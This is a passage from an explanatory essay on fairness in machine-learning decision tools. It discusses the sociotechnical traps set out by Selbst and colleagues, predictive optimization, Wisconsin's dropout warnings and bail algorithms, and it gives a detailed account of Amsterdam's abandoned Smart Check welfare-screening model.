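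The sociologists observed real responses to rankings and scanners rather than to predictive tools. For predictive tools, Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky is stronger evidence than any of the simulations because it is based on real judges' decisions, but it does not show how defendants or the police adapted. The 2025 and 2026 results on subsidies and retraining are about mathematical models.

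Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies before a court fully adopts a tool, but a short pilot could miss much of the response. The romance authors, for example, needed time to learn what Amazon's system rewarded. A pilot that records only the tool's accuracy would also miss the lender's effect on its borrowers, because the stable model's predictions were exactly right. To detect that effect, the lender would have to give some randomly chosen customers the same interest rate regardless of their score, and compare how many in each group missed a payment.

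## The solutionism trap: whether to build a system at all

Designers fall into the solutionism trap when they overlook the possibility that the best solution involves no technology. A pilot study can reveal that a tool changes people's behaviour for the worse, but by then someone has decided to build it.

Even a careful designer who starts with a model and gradually adds context, such as the judge, the local court's practices and the likely reactions of defendants, can use each new fact only to change the model. A designer who learns that people miss hearings because they have no transport will add car ownership as a feature, while a court official who started from the missed hearings might arrange lifts. Selbst and colleagues argue that fair-ML researchers, because their field is rooted in computer science, have no concept of a system without a technical intervention and so never consider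 whether to build one.

### When to stop modelling

Selbst and colleagues describe two situations in which adding context will not fix a model. One is when people disagree politically about what fairness requires, or when their views are shifting. A definition fixed in software can then go out of date, as with American law on disparate impact, which has been shifting since 2025.

Building a system can also be a mistake when the setting is too complex to model. The designer of a pretrial tool might need to know how police, prosecutors and judges each bias the records, whether "failure to appear" mostly identifies people who are poor, and how the local population will change. Some of this would take an impossible amount of data or computation, and some of it can't be measured at all. When important information is missing, an approximation is as likely to make things worse as better. Selbst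 and colleagues therefore recommend studying the likely effects first, and strongly resisting a tool that depends on things nobody can measure.

Taken alone, these conditions would rule out almost any way of making public decisions, since a judge without a tool also applies a disputed idea of fairness and faces the same complexity. The conditions work better as reasons to prefer whichever process is easier to inspect and correct, which could be a published point system in one court and a judge's written reasons in another.

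Selbst and colleagues ask designers to compare a proposed tool with the existing human process and with policies that would make the tool unnecessary. They also accept that designers sometimes have no choice, as in Pennsylvania, where the law requires a risk assessment for sentencing.

### The case against predicting individuals

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues more broadly against systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. A college uses such a system if it admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not if it admits everyone above a fixed test score or trains a model to copy its admissions officers.

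Wang and colleagues searched 387 news reports, research papers, data science competitions and other sources, and found 47 possible examples. They chose eight to study closely because they had serious effects on people, were widespread and still in use, and had enough public documentation. The eight include COMPAS and the health tool that used cost as a label for need, as well as systems that predict child maltreatment, job performance and suicide. Wang and colleagues then worked through the steps of building and using such a system and listed seven flaws.

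| Flaw | Example from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. | A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, so help with schoolwork would achieve little. |
| The label differs from what matters. | An employer judges tutors by their students' ratings, which are often biased. |
| The training data do not match the setting. | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so its thresholds lead to too much detention. |
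| Social outcomes are hard to predict. | A simple model with two features is about as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137. |
| Technical fixes cannot remove unequal performance between groups. | If base rates differ, a calibrated tool cannot have equal false positive rates. |
| Letting people challenge mistakes uses up much of the promised saving. | Dutch officials who relied on an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and the parents had no effective way to respond. |
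| People adapt to the system. | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, giving people less reason to look after them. |

Even a perfectly accurate model would not close the gap between prediction and decision. Economists who favour prediction give the example of carrying an umbrella, which depends only on whether it will rain, because the umbrella does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues found no real policy problem this simple. For example, one proposal would use predicted deaths to decide who gets a hip or knee replacement, since a patient who dies within a year gains little from the operation. Withholding surgery from the riskiest 10% would avoid 10,512 futile operations but also delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Even a perfect forecast of deaths would not show how much each survivor would benefit.

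Wang and colleagues report evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems, but they class the evidence as partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 combinations of flaw and system, including all seven for a life insurance tool. They attribute this to secretive developers and a lack of research.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people should consider such systems illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. To be legitimate, a system must at least be as accurate, fair and efficient as its developers claim. At present, critics have to show that each new system does harm. Wang and colleagues would instead require developers to answer all seven objections before going ahead, and they provide 27 questions to help with this. They would ask for a stronger justification from governments, and for decisions that impose a burden such as detention. A travel agency predicting who might want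 a holiday would need much less justification. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they dropped the phrase "presumptively illegitimate" and argued that the systems fail on their own terms.

Many of the seven flaws also affect human decisions. Job interviewers rely on proxies, and candidates rehearse their answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, but they did not check judges or written rules for the same flaws. Their survey is a good reason to demand evidence from developers, but it does not show that a court would be fairer without a tool. They partly accept this, saying that a flawed system might still be legitimate if every alternative caused other serious harm.

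### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Over half of American public schools had an early warning system for dropouts by 2015. Wisconsin ran one from 2012 to 2023 that used more than 40 facts about each middle school student. The state advised schools to look first at students labeled high-risk, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not prescribe what to do for them or systematically record what schools did.

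*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) follows about 215,000 students for whom the system had made predictions in eighth grade. The system ranked the students well by risk. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low risk graduated from high school on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk.

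The ranking was less accurate for comparing students from different racial groups. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, the system predicted a chance of about 35% for white students and about 60% for non-white students. A school that worked down the list, starting with the lowest predictions, would have reached the white students first, even though the state had introduced the system partly to reduce racial gaps.

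To test whether the labels helped students, Perdomo and colleagues compared those just above and just below the cut-offs. Students whose predicted chance of graduating was just below about 75.5% received a high-risk label, and those just above it received a moderate-risk label. The two groups were otherwise nearly identical, so a difference in their graduation rates would be an effect of the label. Among 1,888 students close to this cut-off, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

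These results are consistent with both no effect and a large one. They also apply only to students near the cut-offs, who were not at greatest risk. A federal trial elsewhere in the Midwest randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, slightly fewer students were chronically absent in those schools than in the others, but the trial found no effect on its other measures, such as suspensions and low grades.

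Perdomo and colleagues then tested whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained two models on data from about 160,000 students. One used all the available data, and the other used only school and district data, such as size, spending, average test scores and local incomes. They tested the models on another 40,000 students and looked at the 11% each model ranked most at risk, because the state labeled about that share high-risk.

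| Students in the riskiest 11% | Model with individual data | Model with only school and district data |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Average test scores | 1.1 standard deviations below the mean | 0.7 standard deviations below the mean |

Perdomo and colleagues argue that both models would lead to the same number of extra graduates. If tutoring raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, tutoring 1,000 students from either group produces 50 more graduates. The individual model's greater accuracy has no effect because both groups contain plenty of students who need help.

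This depends on the help having the same effect on everyone. If tutoring instead prevented one in eight dropouts, it would produce about 49 extra graduates per 1,000 students in the first group and 40 in the second, so individual data would be worth having. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that lower-risk students could also benefit more, since those with better attendance and test scores may need only a little help to graduate. Without records of what schools did, nobody can tell which of these is right.

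Choosing by school also misses struggling students in good schools. For about 10% of the students tested, the individual model predicted less than a 90% chance of graduating, but the school model did not place them in its riskiest group. But schools can use money for smaller classes or better buildings, which the state can't allocate using individual scores. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produce 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools or districts give the state a much more practical way to improve graduation rates.

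The school model works well because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by income, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to places like New York City. The study weakens the case for scoring individuals, but the school model is also predictive, and the state would still need a way to find the schools that need help.

### Better predictions or more help

An agency with limited money can improve its predictions or reach more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, worked out when each is the better choice. In their model, an agency wants to find the worst-off share β of a population and can check a share α. It checks the people with the worst predictions. The value of the system is the share of the worst-off whom it finds:

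V = Pr(Ŷ ≤ t(α) | Y ≤ t(β)),

where Y is a person's real outcome, such as income, and Ŷ is the predicted one. The cut-off t(α) marks the lowest share α of predictions, and t(β) marks the lowest share β of real outcomes. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that the outcomes and the prediction errors follow bell curves and that the errors are unrelated to the predictions. V then depends only on α, β and R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain.

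Suppose an agency wants to find the poorest 200 people in a town of 1,000. It can visit 200 homes, and its predictions have an R² of 0.25. The model gives these results:

| | Homes visited | R² | Poorest people found, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 0.25 | 87 |
| Better predictions | 200 | 0.35 | 98 |
| More visits | 300 | 0.25 | 115 |

The agency would find 11 more people with better predictions and 28 more with more visits. Dividing the second gain by the first gives what Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the prediction-access ratio, here about 2.5. The agency should therefore pay for the visits unless they cost more than about 2.5 times as much as the better predictions.

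They prove that a small increase in α is worth at least as much as an equal increase in R² under common conditions: R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the agency is looking for between 3% and 50% of the population, and it cannot check more people than it is looking for. Better prediction is worth more than a higher α when the agency starts with almost no ability to predict, or when its predictions are nearly perfect and it has just enough capacity.

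Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also used records of 274,515 German jobseekers to predict how long people would stay unemployed. They trained a model on people who lost their jobs in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on people who lost theirs in 2015. Its R² was only 0.15, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15% of periods of unemployment lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. To find three quarters of these cases, an employment office would have to check about 40% of jobseekers.

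Even with this weak model, an office that checked 25% of jobseekers would find 56% of the long-term cases, compared with 25% if it chose people at random. But much of the benefit came from having any reasonable model. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper had an R² about 5% lower and found only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk. An office could use the tree and spend the money it saved on more caseworkers.

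The analysis counts the people found without measuring whether they were helped, and finding more jobseekers achieves little if the office has nothing useful to offer them. It also assumes that checking someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. This is reasonable for an offer of job training but not for pretrial detention, so a court cannot use these results to justify detaining more people.

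### Alternatives without individual predictions

An agency needs to predict who needs help only if it cannot help everyone. A text message costs so little that a court can remind every defendant of the hearing. Wang and colleagues cite 2020 research by Alissa Fishbane and colleagues on summonses for minor offences in New York City. It found that a clearer summons form reduced missed court dates by 13%, and that text message reminders reduced them by 21% in a randomised trial.

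A presumption of release for people facing nonviolent charges needs only the charge, which the court already knows. Philadelphia tried something similar in 2018, when its district attorney stopped asking for cash bail for many less serious charges. Aurélie Ouss and Megan Stevenson found that courts then used low cash bail much less often, with no evidence of an increase in missed court dates or new crimes. But the number of people in detention did not fall. The policy did not bind judges, and it mostly affected people who would have gone home anyway after paying a small bail. The study compared outcomes around a policy change, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Its findings suggest that a simple rule, like a risk score, can fail if judges are free to ignore it.

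When something is scarce, an agency can give priority to broad categories of people. Wang and colleagues point to the first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, which went to groups such as health workers and older people. The age groups reflected predicted risk, but officials could also reward health workers for the dangers they had faced. People could understand the rules, argue about them and plan for their turn. Wang and colleagues also suggest lotteries among qualified applicants for goods such as college places, though they doubt a lottery would suit bail decisions.

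Preventing fraud may also be cheaper than predicting it. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the computer scientist Hilde Weerts points out that a fraud detection algorithm needs continual upkeep and many experts, and suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud instead. Weerts still thinks such algorithms could be acceptable in some cases.

### When the human process is worse

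If an institution rejects a model, people still have to make the decisions, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did after the city dropped its welfare model. Those decisions can be very poor. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe how judges in the American criminal justice system differ widely in their treatment of the same type of defendant.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to see how much it could improve on judges' bail decisions. They estimated that releasing people in order of predicted risk could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. In the main analysis, they call these missed dates "crime"; missing court was the only risk that New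 York law told judges to consider. The judges' mistakes included releasing nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%; more than half of those released missed court.

To reach these estimates, Kleinberg and colleagues had to deal with the selective labels problem, because nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 miss court. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100, and 14 miss court. Because the lenient judge released all 90, their outcomes are on record, and the researchers can calculate what would have happened if the court had also detained the 10 whom the algorithm rated riskiest. If 7 of those 10 missed court, then 11 of the remaining 80 did, which is fewer than the stricter judge's 14.

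The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this was roughly true in New York because the courts assigned cases almost at random. The comparison also assumes that both judges are equally good at noticing things missing from the records.

The estimates of 24.7% and 41.9% require more assumptions because they come from a simulation that ranks all defendants again, including those whom judges had detained. Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that these people would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. If judges detained them for good reasons that the records do not show, the real gains would be smaller. The researchers also assumed that the court always follows the algorithm, but Kentucky's judges did not always follow theirs.

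Kleinberg and colleagues also considered whether the judges might have had other aims, such as preventing violence or reducing racial disparities. They found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined, and that it could reduce crime and racial disparities at the same time. These findings address aims that can be measured from the records, but not others, such as keeping a parent at home with a child.

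### Comparing a tool with people

A fair comparison has to separate how well people judge risk from how strict they are. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that a preference for releasing more people would not look like an error about risk. In Dane County, the judge did better than a tool that was too strict. These results are compatible because a judge can be worse than an algorithm at ranking defendants by risk but still make better decisions than a tool with a badly chosen cut-off.

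A comparison between people and an algorithm should also test both under realistic conditions. An earlier experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that lay people predicted reoffending about as well as the COMPAS algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and found nearly the same result under similar conditions. But algorithms did better than people on three other datasets, especially when participants did not immediately learn whether each prediction was right. Judges seldom get such quick feedback, so the original experiment probably overstated how well people would predict in court.

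If judges will keep making the decisions, the court needs to compare judges with the tool to judges without it, as the Dane County trial did. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants. Adding a risk estimate lowered the probability of a jail or prison sentence from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poorer ones.

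The comparison should also include other ways to spend the same money. In New York, the algorithm reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% in a simulation that assumed full compliance, while text messages reduced them by 21% in a field trial. The two figures cover different groups, since the algorithm ranked people after an arrest and the messages went to people with a summons for a minor offence. A court could compare the options better by randomly assigning defendants to a judge alone, a judge with a risk score, or a judge alone plus text reminders for the defendant, and recording missed hearings and days in jail for each group.

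## All five traps in one project: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

From 2019 to 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a machine learning model for picking out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city compared the model unusually carefully with the caseworkers whose work it would take over. It audited the model for bias, measured the caseworkers' own bias, consulted welfare recipients and tried the model on live applications. It then dropped the project because the model was neither clearly fair nor better than the caseworkers. The record is detailed because the city gave journalists the model and ran their tests for them on data that privacy law barred it from sharing.

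### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home, and the applicant may wait longer for money. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by three news organisations.

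The city wanted Smart Check to take over initial screening from caseworkers, flag fewer people and be right about more of those it flagged. People who receive too much in benefits have to pay it back. The main aim was to prevent this debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025). The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

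Officials also wanted to avoid repeating two Dutch failures. In the childcare benefits scandal, the national tax authorities falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. An algorithm helped select parents for investigation, though how much it contributed is unclear. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported Amnesty International's finding that the authorities had not assessed the human rights risks before using the algorithm.

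The other failure was in Rotterdam, which used a model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its welfare recipients by risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had 315 inputs, including gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random. The code included a script for checking whether the model singled out certain groups, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

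Amsterdam's model had 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It also tried to avoid features such as postcodes, which can reveal a person's ethnic background. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a person's score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation.

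The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the case was worth investigating, a judgment the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half were labeled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. This was another instance of the selective labels problem, because the training data included only cases that someone had already chosen to investigate. The model learned to tell justified investigations from unjustified ones, but it would be used to screen everyone who applied.

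### The council that said no

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after design work began. The council persuaded the city to use fewer features and leave out age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project. Its members argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

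Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the council would probably never have agreed, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. Such distrust seems common among benefit recipients. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers rewarded realistic answers. Offering a hypothetical right of appeal increased trust only slightly.

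### The first model's errors

In May 2022, the city tested the model on applications from the previous eleven months. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

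| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because more of their flags were mistakes.

Officials chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

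With this choice, a model can count as fair and still wrongly flag people with nothing to investigate more often in one group than in another, if the groups differ in how many of their applications need investigation. The 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants whom the model wrongly flagged were 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, so about 40% of all non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. The same calculation gives 53% for Dutch applicants. If the city had reduced the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.70%, the same as for Dutch applicants, it would have met its own definition of fairness. But the model would still have wrongly flagged 34% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants.

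The calculation also implies that 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data and 47% of the Dutch ones were worth investigating. Those shares are so high that the data probably resembled past investigations more than the ordinary applications the model would later receive.

The city ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

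### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the city would cancel the project unless they could correct the bias. They used reweighting, a method from academic research that changes how much each past case counts in training. A standard formula gives a case from group a with label y the weight

w(a, y) = P(a)P(y) / P(a, y).

The top of the fraction is the share of such cases there would be if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is the actual share. In an invented example with 1,000 past cases, investigators found problems in 40% of Western cases and 60% of non-Western ones:

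| | Past cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

In the weighted data, both groups have problems in half of their cases. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions. Smart Check did not use nationality as a feature, but nationality may be correlated with features it did use, such as the number of addresses on file. After reweighting, a feature that mainly separates the two groups is less useful for predicting problems.

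Whether reweighting corrects a bias in the data depends on why the groups differ, as with the written test for delivery drivers. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, a model could learn to associate that group with more fraud. Reweighting counteracts this, but it would hide a real difference if one group made more errors on its forms.

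In testing, reweighting made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. When the city later re-ran the analysis for the journalists, some of the figures differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the conclusions were much the same.

However, the city had corrected only for nationality. The model was still biased against men, and the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and this gap also grew. The city's bias analysis had not covered parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned in a letter that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against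 migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

### The live pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's public register of algorithms.

In the pilot, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. Its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been, so the improvement in accuracy seen in the tests was gone.

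The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold of 0.56 was too low. Lighthouse Reports thinks it was, because a much larger share of cases was worth investigating in the training data than in real life. For a rough calculation, suppose that share was half in the training data but is only 7% among live applications, and nothing else differs. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by (0.07/0.93)/(0.5/0.5), or about 0.075. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 in the training data, but only about 0.096 among live applications, or a 9% chance that an application is worth investigating. The score would have to be 0.93 for an even chance.

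The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but that does not explain why the bias reversed. No one has established the cause. The weights came from past investigations and may have overcorrected when the model screened everyone. Applicants in 2023 may also have differed from earlier ones. Staff decided which flags were mistakes, and in their own screening they had been wrong more often about women and Dutch nationals.

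The reversal could be partly due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, a difference of about 22%. If the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time.

The sources also disagree about what the caseworkers did during the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's register entry describes an enforcement employee checking the model's labels, which may be the human review mentioned in the article. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers depends on comparing it with their earlier work, when the applications may have been different.

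### How well the traps fit

Of the five traps, the portability trap has the best numerical evidence. The city fitted the model and its fairness correction to past investigations, then applied them to all new applicants, and neither the accuracy nor the balance between groups lasted. Reweighting is also the kind of reusable method that worried Selbst and colleagues, since it needs only a group and a label for each case. But Amsterdam built the model for its own use, under its own rules. A statistician could also explain the problem as sampling bias, without mentioning social context. And if the reversal was mostly chance, it is weak evidence of a portability problem.

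The choice of metric fits the formalism trap. The model improved by the city's definition of fairness but got worse by another definition and for parents. The Participation Council's main objections would also have applied to a model with equal error rates, because such a model would still have screened every applicant to find a small number of frauds. However, officials knew about the competing definitions and justified their choice by considering harm to applicants, so they did not simply mistake a formula for fairness. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city's elected council, thought that questions such as when profiling is justified were political. The elected council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

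The city's register entry describes the human decisions around the model, which matter for the framing trap. After a flag, one enforcement employee checked whether the application needed investigation, another investigated it, and someone in the income department made the final decision. The income department could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. Equal false positive shares for the model therefore did not guarantee equal shares of needless investigations. But it is unclear whether staff departed from the model more often for some groups than for others. The city also used training and written instructions to stop staff from trusting the model too much.

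Solutionism is harder to judge. The city spent about two years on the design before it asked welfare recipients what they thought, and went ahead after their Participation Council told it to stop. But officials rejected the option of building nothing rather than overlooking it, since the council had raised it with them. The city's handbook for developers also warned about solutionism. De Koning said the city wanted to see whether the model would work and had not committed to using it.

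The project offers almost no evidence of the ripple effect trap. The pilot lasted only a few months, which was too short for applicants to learn what raised their scores or for the model's flags to become training data for a later version. Henk Kroon, who helps people with welfare claims, feared that officials would hide behind the technology and that errors would become harder to correct, but this was a prediction. The clearest change in the organisation's behaviour came from auditing the model for bias, which led the city to measure its caseworkers' bias too.

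### A successful test or the wrong problem

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the elected council that he was stopping the pilot. De Koning and others had wanted about another year to improve the model. Groot Wassink later said that an algorithm with so much bias would have been very hard to justify.

One view is that the test worked as intended. The city decided beforehand that the model had to be unbiased and better than caseworkers, found that it was neither, and ended the test after about 1,600 applications. By contrast, Rotterdam used its model for about four years.

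Critics think the city spent its money on the wrong problem. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled that a colleague had suggested the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, and other advocates said that recipients' real problems were benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the duty to report every change in their circumstances, and the city's distrust of them. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

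These views are compatible. The pilot was a reasonable test of whether Smart Check screened better than caseworkers, despite the doubts about the comparison. It could not show whether better screening was a good way to keep people out of debt, because the city did not test screening against the critics' alternatives.

Dropping the model also left the city with a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to that process was also a decision. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said her group had always held that view.

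### What Amsterdam has done since

The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times. Groot Wassink described another plan in the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the elected council drafted in 2024. In addition to the checks staff make when something looks suspicious, the city would check people at random to see whether bias plays a part. Random checks would avoid the selective labels problem.

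The city also stopped penalizing honest mistakes. Since 1 September 2024, under the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit Beleidsregels Handhaving, Participatiewet, IOAW, IOAZ en Bbz 2021* (2024), it has fined or warned only people who deliberately withhold information. The national definition of fraud also covers accidental breaches. The change requires no prediction and protects people whether their mistakes are detected by a caseworker or a model.

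The Participation Council no longer exists. In January 2024, the elected council repealed the ordinance that had set it up, because an evaluation found that the participation system was not working properly. The decision, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024), does not mention Smart Check. Until a new participation system was ready, the city planned to consult organisations that represent welfare recipients.

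Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Pressure to stop such profiling has since grown nationally. In May 2026, the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism recommended halting data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until there are safeguards, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). A month later, Amnesty International's *Risk Profiling Systems Used to Identify Potential Offenders Breach International Law* (2026) called for a complete ban, including in social security.

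The national benefits agency already has an algorithm that is closer to what de Zwart suggested. Since 2022, the agency has used it to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024, and the algorithm had identified most of them. But in 2025, the national audit office found serious flaws in it and warned that fraud investigators could read the advisers' notes. The agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

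## Ways to bring context back in, and objections to the account

Amsterdam designed Smart Check first and consulted welfare recipients later. Selbst and colleagues instead recommend that designers go through the five traps in reverse, first considering whether to build anything and setting the model's boundary last.

### The traps in reverse order

Selbst and colleagues use pretrial risk assessment to show how this would work.

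| Trap | Question for the designer | What to do in a pretrial case |
|---|---|---|
| Solutionism | Is a technical solution appropriate here? | Study the likely effects of a risk score on a court that wants to detain fewer people. Compare it with judges working alone and with policies that make a score unnecessary. |
| Ripple effect | Will the problem stay the same once people use the tool? | Consult someone who knows the court, and run a pilot to see whether judges follow the recommendations. |
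| Formalism | Can the tool handle what people mean by fairness, including fair procedure and disagreement? | Choose a model that people can interpret, and give defence lawyers a formal way to challenge a score. |
| Portability | Does the model fit this setting? | Assume that any ready-made algorithm may need changes, even one labelled "fair". Write down its intended uses and limits. |
| Framing | Does the model include the data and people that affect fairness here? | State which decision the fairness criterion covers, such as release or detention rather than a score for dangerousness. |

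This order can save a lot of work. If a court finds that most people who miss hearings forgot about them, it can send text reminders and doesn't have to choose a fairness metric for a score. A later answer can also reopen an earlier question. If a pilot suggests that the score leads judges to neglect rehabilitation, Selbst and colleagues would ask again whether the tool should exist.

They also let designers go ahead with problems unresolved, as long as the designers publish their findings on all five traps as limits of the work. This is realistic, but a vendor could still sell the tool after listing its limits in a manual that the judge might never read.

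The result of the procedure also depends on who carries it out. A company that sells risk scores has little reason to conclude that a court should buy text messages instead, so the court would do better to answer the solutionism question itself before hiring anyone.

*AI Development for the Public Interest* recommends the same order but calls it only a first step, because knowing about the traps does not give engineers the tools to anticipate harm. Researchers have since proposed several such tools.

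### Diagrams of causes and feedback

*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) proposes that designers work with the people affected by a problem to diagram it before defining a learning task. The paper borrows its method, community based system dynamics, which has been used in public health, ecology and social work.

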